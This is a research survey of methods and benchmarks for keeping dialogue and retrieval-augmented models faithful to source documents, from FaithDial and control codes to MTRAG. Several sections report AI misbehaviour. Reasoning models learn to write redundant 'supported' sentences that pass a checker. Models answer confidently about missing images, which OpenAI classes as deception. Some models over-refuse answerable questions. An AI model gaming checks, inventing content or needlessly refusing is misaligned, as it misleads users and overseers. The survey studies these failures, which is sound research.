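In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) gave models the sentence that the wizard had clicked, with no retrieval step, and tried to make the replies keep to it. The existing training data made this difficult. Of its 73,571 wizard replies, 44% used the first person, and an entailment classifier judged that the source sentence entailed only 23%.

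Their method, known as CTRL, adds three codes to the start of each training example. The codes describe the gold reply:

- Objective voice: whether the reply avoids first-person words such as "I" and "my".
- Lexical precision: whether the share of the reply's words that also occur in the source sentence is high, medium or low.
- Entailment: whether the classifier judges that the source sentence entails the reply.

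The codes join the source text and dialogue history in the model's input, and the training loss is otherwise the usual one.

When the model generates replies, the researchers always set the codes to objective, high and entailed. During training, the model can still learn conversational English from a wizard's anecdote, but it learns to associate anecdotes with codes that it never receives when generating replies.

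The team also tried resampling, which needs no retraining. The model generates up to ten replies to a message and stops once one meets all three criteria. Three raters used a scale from 1 to 5 to score 100 replies from each version of the language model T5.

| T5 version | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
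| Control codes | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Both | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The codes made the replies much more faithful and slightly less relevant. They also made the model copy more. The lexical precision code directly targets word overlap with the source, but the entailment code increased copying slightly more. Used alone, the entailment code raised the share of T5's words that came from the source from 63.9% to 77.7%, compared with 76.1% for the lexical precision code. The classifier probably labels near-copies as entailed more often than other replies, so the training replies marked as entailed would mostly be near-copies. With all three codes, the share was 84.2%.

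None of the three criteria uses the dialogue history, so the codes don't encourage the model to answer the other speaker. In one example, a speaker says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard to ride. GPT-2 with the codes replies that unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking, nearly copying its source sentence. In another, a speaker asks whether George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. The source sentence credits Michael Boehm, and the reply is "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". This reply is wrong even though it avoids the first person and takes most of its words from the source.

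In an appendix, Rashkin and colleagues report a simpler alternative. They discarded every training reply that failed any of the three criteria and trained T5, without codes, on the roughly 12,000 that remained. On familiar topics, the classifier judged 91.9% of this model's replies to be entailed, compared with 89.0% for the model with codes. A sixth of the data was therefore enough to match the codes on automatic measures, although no human raters scored this version. Filtering can only select from existing replies, and most that pass are probably close to copies of the source text.

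### Rewriting the training replies

Dziri and colleagues wanted training replies that were faithful and still conversational, so they built FaithDial by having ten crowdworkers revise 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. After several trial rounds of training, the workers classified each wizard reply and rewrote it if it was hallucinated, generic or uncooperative. They had to paraphrase the source sentence, and automatic checks stopped them from copying parts of it. If the sentence didn't answer the question, they had to say so in the new reply and then offer something the sentence did contain. A linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker each day.

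The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, because a follow-up question often made no sense once they had removed the anecdote it referred to. In the surfing conversation, the apprentice originally asks where the wizard likes to surf. In FaithDial, the wizard has just said it is a bot, so the apprentice instead asks whether there are waves outside the ocean. Three other workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful.

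The researchers trained one version of T5 on the original conversations and another on FaithDial, then tested both on the same FaithDial conversations. Human raters found hallucination in 55.8% of 200 replies from the first version and 23.2% from the second. FaithDial has only about a third as much training data as the original, so the quality of the replies mattered more than their number. Training on the original data first and then on FaithDial lowered the hallucination rate to 20.9%.

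This is the clearest evidence that unfaithful training replies cause hallucination, but it also shows that they aren't the only cause. Only 5.6% of the edited replies contained hallucination, yet the model trained on them hallucinated about four times as often. The model itself, its earlier training or the way it picks words must account for much of the remaining hallucination.

The change in how models handle unanswerable questions looks even larger. Raters judged that 83.2% of the best FaithDial system's replies to 200 such questions were appropriate, compared with 33.3% for a system trained on the original data. The two systems also used different training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The data probably explains most of the difference, because FaithDial contains many examples of a wizard admitting that the source has no answer.

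### Contrastive training and loss truncation

The best FaithDial system adds a contrastive loss. The ordinary loss raises the probability of the gold reply but never shows the model a bad reply to the same message. The contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, compares the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_k}}$$

Here *s*₀ is the faithful reply's score, and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores of up to eight unfaithful ones. A score measures how well a reply matches its context, which is the dialogue history and source text. The model represents the context as one list of numbers and the reply as another, multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results. If the faithful reply scores 2 and the only unfaithful reply scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the unfaithful reply scores 3 instead, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the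 faithful reply's score and lowering the unfaithful one's.

Some of the unfaithful replies are original wizard replies that workers had labelled as hallucination. For the others, software swapped a verb or a name in the source sentence, and a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia wrote a reply based on the altered sentence.

Loss truncation discards the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that a reply is hard to predict when its content isn't in the source text.

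The table shows results for T5 with each method. The critic is FaithCritic, a classifier trained on FaithDial's labels. Raters scored cooperativeness and engagingness from 1 to 4, but only for replies they had judged faithful.

| T5 version | Training data | Hallucination: critic | Hallucination: people | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
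| Control codes | Original | 45.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Loss truncation | Original | 41.4% | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| Plain | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Control codes | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Loss truncation | FaithDial | 4.0% | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 |
| Contrastive loss | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Loss truncation cut hallucination by 13 points on the original data and barely reduced cooperativeness. It made no real difference on FaithDial, presumably because few bad examples were left to discard. The contrastive loss lowered the hallucination rate from 23.2% to 19.9%. Dziri and colleagues report that difference as statistically significant, but two independent samples of 200 replies would often differ by three points by chance. The contrastive model's higher scores for cooperation and engagement are better evidence for the method.

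The critic flagged hallucination in almost none of the contrastive model's replies, but human raters found it in one in five. Even if every flagged reply did contain a hallucination, the critic caught at most 7% of the hallucinated replies that the raters' figure implies.

The critic is much more accurate on models trained on the original data, where its hallucination rates are within ten points of the human ones. If it were just too lenient, it would have badly underestimated the rates for those models too. This fits the earlier suggestion that the critic partly detects the original wizards' style, which models trained on FaithDial rarely use. The contrastive loss makes the underestimate worse, because it trains the model to avoid the same kind of wizard replies that the critic was trained to flag. The critic's score then mainly measures how well the model avoids those replies, while the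 errors people still find are of other kinds.

### Faithfulness and cooperation

The same table shows that the control codes reduced cooperativeness. On the original data, they lowered hallucination by about 12 points, but cooperativeness fell by one point on a four-point scale. Switching to FaithDial without the codes lowered hallucination by almost 33 points and raised cooperativeness by 0.66. Adding the codes to the FaithDial model lowered cooperativeness by more than a point, and the gain in faithfulness was small enough to be due to chance.

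The trade-off seems to come from copying rather than from faithfulness itself. A model that learns to be faithful by repeating its source sentence will repeat it whatever the other speaker says, as CTRL's many uncooperative replies in the earlier audit suggest. The replies by FaithDial's writers gave the model examples of another way to be faithful. In the paramedic conversation, the contrastive model replies that it is a bot and so can't be a paramedic, then describes what paramedics do. It hallucinates less than plain T5 trained on the original data and also copies less, with a word overlap with the source of 55.8 out of 100, compared with 61.7 for T5.

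The benefit is smaller when the conversation differs from the training data. Dziri and colleagues also tested the FaithDial-trained T5 on other datasets and compared it with versions of T5 trained on those datasets.

| Tested on | Trained on | Hallucination | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Topical-Chat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |
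| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |

Hallucination fell by 20 to 30 points, but cooperativeness also fell, by 0.46 on Topical-Chat and 0.14 on CMU-DoG. The paper's text reports lower engagingness on both datasets, although its table shows a rise on CMU-DoG. The speakers in these datasets often chat as equals, so a partner that keeps supplying facts fits in less well. In a conversation about *Mean Girls*, the FaithDial model responds that it is a 2004 film directed by Mark Waters. The model trained on CMU-DoG responds with a bet that the film will win the Oscars, which is friendlier but makes no sense for a film from 2004.

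### Changing how the model picks words

Decoding methods adjust the probabilities from which a model picks each word, without changing the model itself. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested one on Chinese-language conversations about films, music and travel in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*. They were concerned with source text that is only partly relevant and leads the model off the subject.

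The model computes each word's probability twice. One pass uses the full dialogue history *D* and the source text *K*. The other uses the source text with only the last message *q*. The method picks the word with the largest difference:

$$w_i = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{w}\;\big[\,p(w \mid D, K, w_{<i}) - \lambda_i\, p(w \mid q, K, w_{<i})\,\big]$$

A word loses most of its advantage if the source text makes it likely regardless of the conversation, but keeps it if the word fits both. The weight λ shrinks to 30% of its previous value with each word, so the method mainly affects the beginning of a reply.

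Annotators classed replies as factual, generic or spurious (containing false information). With the method, spurious replies from GLM, a 10-billion-parameter model, fell from 38.95% to 17.33%, and generic replies barely increased. The percentages for GLM without the method add up to 105, so at least one is wrong. If the error is in the spurious figure, the true starting point would be about 34%, and the improvement would still be large. Spurious replies from a smaller model fell by a similar amount, from 49.75% to 30.45%, but it also gave more generic replies.

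The improvement was much smaller when people chatted with GLM freely. The average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.226 to 0.191. Coherence and informativeness each dropped by about 1% or less. In an online trial with over 300 participants, conversations averaged 32.3 rounds with the method and 30.5 without it.

While Yu and colleagues reduce the pull of the source text, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, strengthen it. Before a language model turns its scores for the next word into probabilities, their method adds a bonus to every word that occurs in the source text:

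$$\tilde{l}(w) = \begin{cases} l(w) + \delta & \text{if } w \text{ occurs in the source text}\\ l(w) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bonus of 1 makes a source word about 2.7 times as likely relative to words outside the source. In a more elaborate version, the bonus is larger when the source text changes the model's predictions more. Another version gives larger bonuses to the words that seem most relevant at that point in the reply.

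The team tested the method on summarisation and question answering, not dialogue, using open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On questions where the passage adds to the model's parametric knowledge, the version with relevance bonuses answered 60% to 73% correctly, ahead of three other decoding methods on every model. When the passage contradicted that knowledge, it did far worse than ADACAD, one of the three. Llama 3, for example, scored 32% with the bonuses and 87% with ADACAD. The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much the method improves on it.

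In conversation, a bonus for source words could well bring back the problem with control codes, since it rewards a word for being in the source whether or not it helps answer the other speaker. The bonus is also the same whether the word is used correctly or incorrectly. For example, most of the words in the reply that credits George Foreman with Michael Boehm's invention would receive the bonus.

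### Rewards for faithful reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer receives the full score even if the model reached it by misreading the document.

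Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how often small reasoning models make claims that the source document doesn't support. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B news articles with questions and had an LLM judge check its answers and every sentence of its reasoning against the articles. The articles supported 67.4% of the answers, but only 6% of the reasoning chains had no unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences had little bearing on the answer. When the team counted only the steps that mattered most, 39.1% of the chains had no unsupported steps.

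The training method FaithRL uses an automatic checker to compare each reasoning sentence with the document. If the final answer is right, it rewards supported sentences and penalises unsupported ones. If the answer is wrong, it penalises the whole chain of reasoning. FaithRL also cuts the chain at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare two continuations of the same beginning.

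| Model | Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Reward for the answer only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

The figures are averages over five question-answering datasets, and accuracy is measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Rewarding only the answer made Qwen3's answers less faithful than before training. It made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful, but that model's reasoning became less faithful as training went on. FaithRL avoided both problems, although it improved Qwen3's faithfulness by little more than a point.

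The second attempt from the cut seems to matter more than the rewards for individual sentences. Without it, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, almost the same as with no training. The sentence rewards also taught the model to write supported but redundant sentences, which passed the checker without advancing the reasoning, so the team had to add a penalty for repetition. This resembles the copying that control codes produce, since in both cases the model meets the criterion without doing what the researchers wanted.

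A different method with the same name, described by Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, deals with the choice between guessing and abstaining. The team trained models on questions that require facts from several documents, some of them made unanswerable by a missing document. Let *x*₀ be the share of questions the model handles correctly before training and *y*₀ the share on which it hallucinates, which here means giving a wrong answer. The reward for each attempt is

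$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct answer or a justified abstention}\\ 0 & \text{for abstaining on an answerable question}\\ -x_0 & \text{for a hallucinated answer}\end{cases}$$

On an answerable question, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* *y*₀ − (1 − *p*) *x*₀, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *x*₀/(*x*₀ + *y*₀). Llama 3.1 8B started at 54.1% correct (*x*₀) and 32.8% hallucinated (*y*₀) on the training dataset, so its threshold was about 62%. Under the usual scheme, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected reward. Gui and colleagues also adjust the training signal for each reasoning step according to whether the required evidence supports it.

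| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three datasets | Correct | Hallucinated | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
| CRaFT (fine-tuning on refusals) | 57.1% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two. CRaFT and FaithRL hallucinate about equally often, but CRaFT refuses a third of the questions, even though the documents contain the answers. For a user, these refusals are like uncooperative replies in dialogue, and a table of hallucination rates alone would not show them.

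Neither reward method has been shown to work in conversation, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. Both methods need a known correct answer so that a program can score thousands of attempts, but a remark about surfing has no single correct reply. A reward for dialogue would have to judge both whether a reply responds properly to the other speaker and whether the source supports it, and raters in the FaithDial experiments had to score these separately.

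## Experiments that alter or withhold the document

In some experiments, researchers keep the trained model and the question fixed and change only the source text. They swap one fact for another, remove the sentence that contains the answer, or leave out the document altogether.

Researchers alter the document because they can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model used it. Suppose a passage says that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and a model asked who won answers "Argentina". The model could have taken the name from the passage or from parametric knowledge. If a researcher changes the name in the passage to Croatia and the model's answer changes too, the edit must have caused the switch, since nothing else was different. If the model still answers "Argentina", it is relying on parametric knowledge or on clues elsewhere in the passage.

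Almost all of these experiments use single questions rather than conversations.

### Documents that contradict the model's knowledge

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this kind of swap in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software took questions whose answer was a name or other entity and replaced that answer in the accompanying passage with a different entity. In their example, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, and the software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the country's declaration of war in April 1917. The model answered "Germany" with both the original and the altered passage.

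They summarised a model's behaviour with a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 30 times in 100, the substitute 60 times and another answer 10 times has a ratio of 0.33. The ratio leaves out the other answers, so a model can score well even if it often gives neither the original nor the substitute.

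Models of the time often still gave the original answer when the passage was altered, and larger models did so more often. Adding altered passages to the training data greatly reduced this and improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 4% to 7%.

The swap also makes many passages implausible. A declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917 looks like a mistake, and the rest of the passage may still point to Germany. A model that answers "Germany" could be ignoring the text, or it could be reading closely and rejecting one word, but the ratio counts both as memorisation.

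Results on altered passages also depend on how the model picks its words, as the decoding experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea beyond swapped names. It has about 4,900 problems of three types:

- Counterfactual: a passage argues at length for a wrong answer to a school science question, and the model should choose that answer. The paper's title gives the flavour with a Moon made of marshmallows.
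- Inconsistent: two passages support different answers, and the model should report the conflict.
- Unanswerable: the passage is on the right subject, but the researchers have removed the evidence for the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

Even the strongest models of 2024 often failed on FaithEval, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The benchmark's inconsistent passages support two conflicting answers, a case that the entailment definition handles badly. Neither answer counts as correct unless the model points out the conflict.

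The counterfactual problems assume that a model should follow a false document. This assumption is right when the document has authority over the question. If a shop's policy page allows refunds for 30 days and the model remembers 14, the model should tell the customer 30. The same goes for questions about a novel's plot or news more recent than the model's training. But the assumption is wrong when the reader wants the truth and the document is just one source of it. If someone asks about a safe dose and supplies a leaflet that misprints it, the model should not repeat the misprinted dose as advice.

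In the leaflet case, the best reply reports the document's claim and warns that it looks wrong. A multiple-choice test does not allow that reply, and a strict check for support would reject the warning. A low score on counterfactual passages can therefore mean that the model ignores documents, or that it detects false ones but has no permitted way to flag them.

### Documents that lack the answer

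When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the search may have failed to find the right passage, or the model may have misread it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a source text sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question definitively. A judge can decide this from the question and the text without knowing the correct answer, so the label can also apply to live questions. The team used an LLM judge to label whole datasets, then compared the models' answers when the text was sufficient with their answers when it was not.

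The large models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did very well when the text contained enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, they didn't reliably recognise this and often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

Models also gave a fair number of correct answers when the text was insufficient. Sometimes they combined one step from the text with another from parametric knowledge. These answers are useful to the person asking, but they are unsupported by the text.

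Surprisingly, Gemma gave wrong answers more often with an insufficient document than with no document (66.1% of questions versus 10.2%). It mostly abstained when it had no document but mostly answered when it had one on the right subject.

A plausible explanation is that a relevant passage makes a question look answerable. Suppose someone asks when a museum reopened, and the passage says only that it closed for repairs in 2019. Little would prompt a model to give a date without the passage, but the passage supplies the museum's name, a reason for the closure and a year of the right form, so the model can easily answer "2019" or guess a year or two later. Training may add to the effect, because in many question-answering datasets the passage nearly always contains the answer. The comparison doesn't test either explanation, but it fits the finding by Shuster and colleagues that extra passages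 can increase errors in dialogue.

Joren and colleagues sorted existing texts rather than altering them, so the two groups contain different questions. Questions for which a search finds nothing adequate are probably harder or more obscure, which may explain some of the extra errors. FaithEval's unanswerable passages avoid this problem because the researchers removed the evidence themselves.

The team also combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when a system should hold back an answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, instead trained small models on text with most names masked, which left the models little to recall. These models beat ordinary ones by about three points when the search had found the right passage and by about eight when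 it hadn't.

### No document at all

The simplest test is to remove the document completely. If a user asks about a chart but attaches nothing, any statement about what the chart shows is unsupported, so a judge does not need to check it against a source.

OpenAI ran this test with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It deleted every image and measured how often a model answered anyway. The *GPT-5* system card (2025) reports that o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes o3's replies as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

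According to the card, OpenAI brought the rate down by removing important content from users' requests during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The test closely resembles this training, so the drop shows that a model can learn to notice a missing image, but not that it has become better at abstaining in general. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3.

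The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the prompt specified the form of the answer.

| Model (with reasoning) | Answered without the image: strict format | Answered without the image: lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI found that prompts such as "Only output an integer" accounted for part of the increase. GPT-5.2 followed this instruction even though doing so meant it couldn't say that the image was missing. But GPT-5.2 also did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 with lenient formats, so strict formats can't be the whole explanation. The same strict instructions didn't make GPT-5.1 more likely to answer.

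OpenAI classifies these results as "deception", which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The missing-image test only records whether the model attempted an answer, so it can't distinguish a model that detects the missing image and answers anyway from one that fails to detect it. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitors flagged deception of all types in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The overall deception rate can therefore fall even if a model gets much worse at handling missing files, because requests with missing files are probably a small part of the traffic.

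Anthropic ran a similar test with 500 prompts that mention a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Mythos avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 91.8% of the time. With 500 prompts, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

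These scores are the share of prompts without hallucination, although the article itself later calls them hallucination rates of around 90%. *Is Claude Mythos the Most Dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a hallucination chart in the Mythos card has a caption that seems to contradict its title, and attributes this to a labelling mistake. The scores also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because an unfilled placeholder is a different problem from a deleted chart.

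### Long documents and the instruction not to make things up

Developers often tell a model to answer only from the document and not to invent anything. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested what this instruction does when the document is very long.

The researchers used the novels of Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, about two million tokens in all, and had software summarise parts of them to produce texts of different lengths. They then inserted invented facts about the characters. A model may have been trained on Balzac's novels, but its training data didn't include the invented facts, so a correct answer has to come from the text.

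Each quiz had 30 questions. Some could be answered with a fact as stated, some required an inference from the facts, and some were about things not in the text. The researchers put the facts in one paragraph, placed it at ten depths, from near the start to the end, and used ten text lengths, up to the longest input they allowed each model.

The standard prompt told the model to give the answer in the text or the most logical one that followed directly from it. The second prompt added that if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story", and ended with "Don't make it up." Because the second prompt both prohibited invention and gave the model an approved way to abstain, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

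The table gives the results at each model's maximum length, averaged over the ten depths. The first figure in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second for the prompt with the added instruction.

| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Stated facts found | Inferences correct | Missing facts handled faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
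| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The instruction had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini, which invented fewer answers but also denied that many facts were in the text when they were. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss the "safety tax", though the more usual term is over-refusal. Their averages for Gemini and Claude barely changed, although they write that the instruction improved faithfulness in nearly all the models. Gemini invented an answer to about one in seven questions about missing facts, even when told not to.

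The position of information in the text affected the two weaker models. Across all lengths, GPT-5 mini's success at finding stated facts fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude did best near the beginning and end, and its score for inferences dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. The other two models found stated facts almost perfectly at every position.

In this study, "faithfulness" has a narrower meaning than usual: the model's score on questions about missing facts. A model that answers "not mentioned" to every question gets 100%, although it is useless. GPT-5 mini did almost exactly that in a second experiment, in which the researchers scattered ten facts through a text of maximum length.

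| Where the ten facts were | Stated facts found | Inferences correct | Missing facts handled faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100% → 70% | 90% → 90% | 40% → 90% |
| Mostly near the two ends | 100% → 70% | 100% → 60% | 60% → 60% |
| Mostly around the middle | 60% → 0% | 60% → 0% | 80% → 100% |
| Packed tightly around the middle | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The scores in the last column are perfect exactly where the model found nothing, so someone who saw only that column would choose the version that fails completely. Faithfulness has to be read together with recall, the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly.

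One way to combine them is to ask how often the model responds correctly overall. If *u* is the share of questions that the text can't answer, *r* is recall and *f* is faithfulness in this narrow sense, then

$$\text{correct responses} = (1-u)\,r + u f$$

A model that refuses everything has *r* = 0 and *f* = 1, so it responds correctly only to the unanswerable share of questions, *u*. For GPT-5 mini, averaged over all lengths and both types of answerable question, the instruction lowered *r* from about 96% to 91% and raised *f* from 74% to 90%. It therefore helps if more than about 24% of users' questions are unanswerable. At the maximum length, where the instruction lowers *r* far more, the threshold is about 52%. Both thresholds assume that an invented answer and a needless refusal are equally bad. A developer who thinks an invented answer is worse would set them lower.

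The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Each arrangement of facts had one quiz per prompt, with ten questions of each type, and the model answered all 30 questions in a single output. If it treated the text as irrelevant from early in that output, all ten failures could have that single cause. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.00001 for the difference between ten correct answers and none, but the test assumes that the answers are independent.

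Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also attribute the failures to the facts being spread out. This doesn't fit the results for GPT-5 mini, which found every fact under the standard prompt when they were spread evenly and none when they were packed around the middle. Position explains those results better. As evidence for their explanation, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili cite Claude, which made few correct inferences even when the facts were near the ends, but Claude struggled with almost every arrangement at that length.

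The grader was GPT-5 mini itself. A person checked 60 of its grades and agreed with 59, so the choice of grader probably made little difference. The models tested were the cheaper versions that companies use for high volumes of work, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

### Copying and recall inside the model

All these experiments infer what a model relied on from its answers. Interpretability researchers try to determine this by examining the model's internal computation. A typical language model has a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current one, so they can carry a name from the source text into the reply. Feed-forward networks then process each word's representation separately, and earlier research linked them to stored facts.

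Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured both parts while Llama models wrote replies from retrieved text. Each attention head's external context score, *E*, is the similarity between the representations of the source words it weighted most heavily and that of the word being written. Each feed-forward network's parametric knowledge score, *P*, is how much the model's predictions for the next word changed from just before the network acted to just after.

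Replies with hallucinations tended to have low context scores in heads that specialise in copying, and high parametric scores in certain later layers. The detector combines the two:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{l} P_l - \beta \sum_{h} E_h$$

The sums cover the selected layers *l* and heads *h*, α and β are weights, and a higher *H* means hallucination is more likely.

A correlation like this could arise without either part causing the error. The probes that CH-Wang and colleagues trained have the same limitation. To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the selected feed-forward networks. Faithful replies were less likely after these changes than after the same changes to other heads and networks. In a separate test, they strengthened the heads and weakened the networks while the model wrote, and an LLM judge rated the replies more truthful.

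This is reasonable evidence that these parts influence how closely a reply follows its source. It is weaker evidence that they explain any particular hallucination, because intervening on many replies shows an average effect. The parametric score also measures any change a network makes to the prediction, including changes related to grammar, so calling all of it "stored knowledge" is an interpretation.

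Copying and recall are also not neatly divided between attention heads and feed-forward networks, because some heads favour memorised facts. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Some attention heads favoured the answer in the text, and others favoured the memorised one. By adjusting the strength of a single head, they could make a model give the answer in the text 88% of the time. This is a more direct causal test than ReDeEP's because changing one component produces the predicted switch, but it covers only one type of fact, in small models, with a one-word answer.

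Neither study tested whether the adjusted model still responds well to another speaker. Strengthening the copying heads might make replies more faithful by making the model repeat its source, as control codes did.

### What changes in a conversation

In a conversation, a model can rely on the dialogue history as well as the document and its parametric knowledge. Suppose a model answers a question from memory, and the user then supplies a document that contradicts the answer. The model may repeat its earlier answer to stay consistent. The user may also have repeated the wrong answer or built a plan on it. None of the experiments above includes a situation like this, so the rates they report could be too low or too high for dialogue.

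Over-refusal could also have different effects in a conversation than in a quiz, where a needless "not mentioned" loses one mark. The user can rephrase the question or point to the right page, and the model may then recover, or it may repeat the refusal because it has already given it once. The multi-turn benchmark MTRAG-UN and the SemEval-2026 competition include unanswerable questions, but they don't pair each conversation with an otherwise identical one in which the document holds the answer.

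Wizard of Wikipedia would suit a paired experiment, because each reply depends on one recorded sentence that a researcher could alter or delete. CH-Wang and colleagues altered such sentences, including the one about Elvis, but only to create mismatches with replies that people had already written. The missing step is to give a model the altered sentence with the same dialogue history and examine its reply about Elvis.

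## Benchmarks of current models given a document

MTRAG, in which a model receives a conversation and some passages and writes the next reply, is the closest current equivalent of Wizard of Wikipedia. The other main benchmarks leave out part of the Wizard of Wikipedia task. FACTS Grounding supplies a document but no earlier conversation, and some newer tests require the model to find its own sources.

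### Multi-turn tests: MTRAG and MTRAG-UN

Katsis and colleagues built MTRAG from 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. The documents are Wikipedia articles, posts from a financial advice forum, government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation. An annotator played the user and talked to a working RAG system. After each question, the annotator removed irrelevant passages, searched for better ones and corrected the system's reply. Annotators edited 92% of replies, and each conversation took 30 to 60 minutes.

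Nearly every turn then became one of 842 tasks, in which the model receives the whole conversation up to and including a user's question and has to answer it. The earlier replies are the corrected versions, so the model, unlike a deployed assistant, never has to continue from its own mistakes.

In the "reference" setting, the model gets the passages the annotators marked as relevant. In full retrieval, it gets the top five passages from a search. Those five contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones, even after a language model had rewritten each question to make sense on its own.

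MTRAG-UN, from Rosenthal and colleagues, has 666 tasks, each from a different new conversation, and is designed to be harder than MTRAG. The documents answer 28% of the questions only partially or not at all, compared with 15% in MTRAG. Only 8% of the tasks are opening questions, which are easier for models. The benchmark also adds underspecified questions, which can be read in several ways, so the model should ask the user which meaning they intended.

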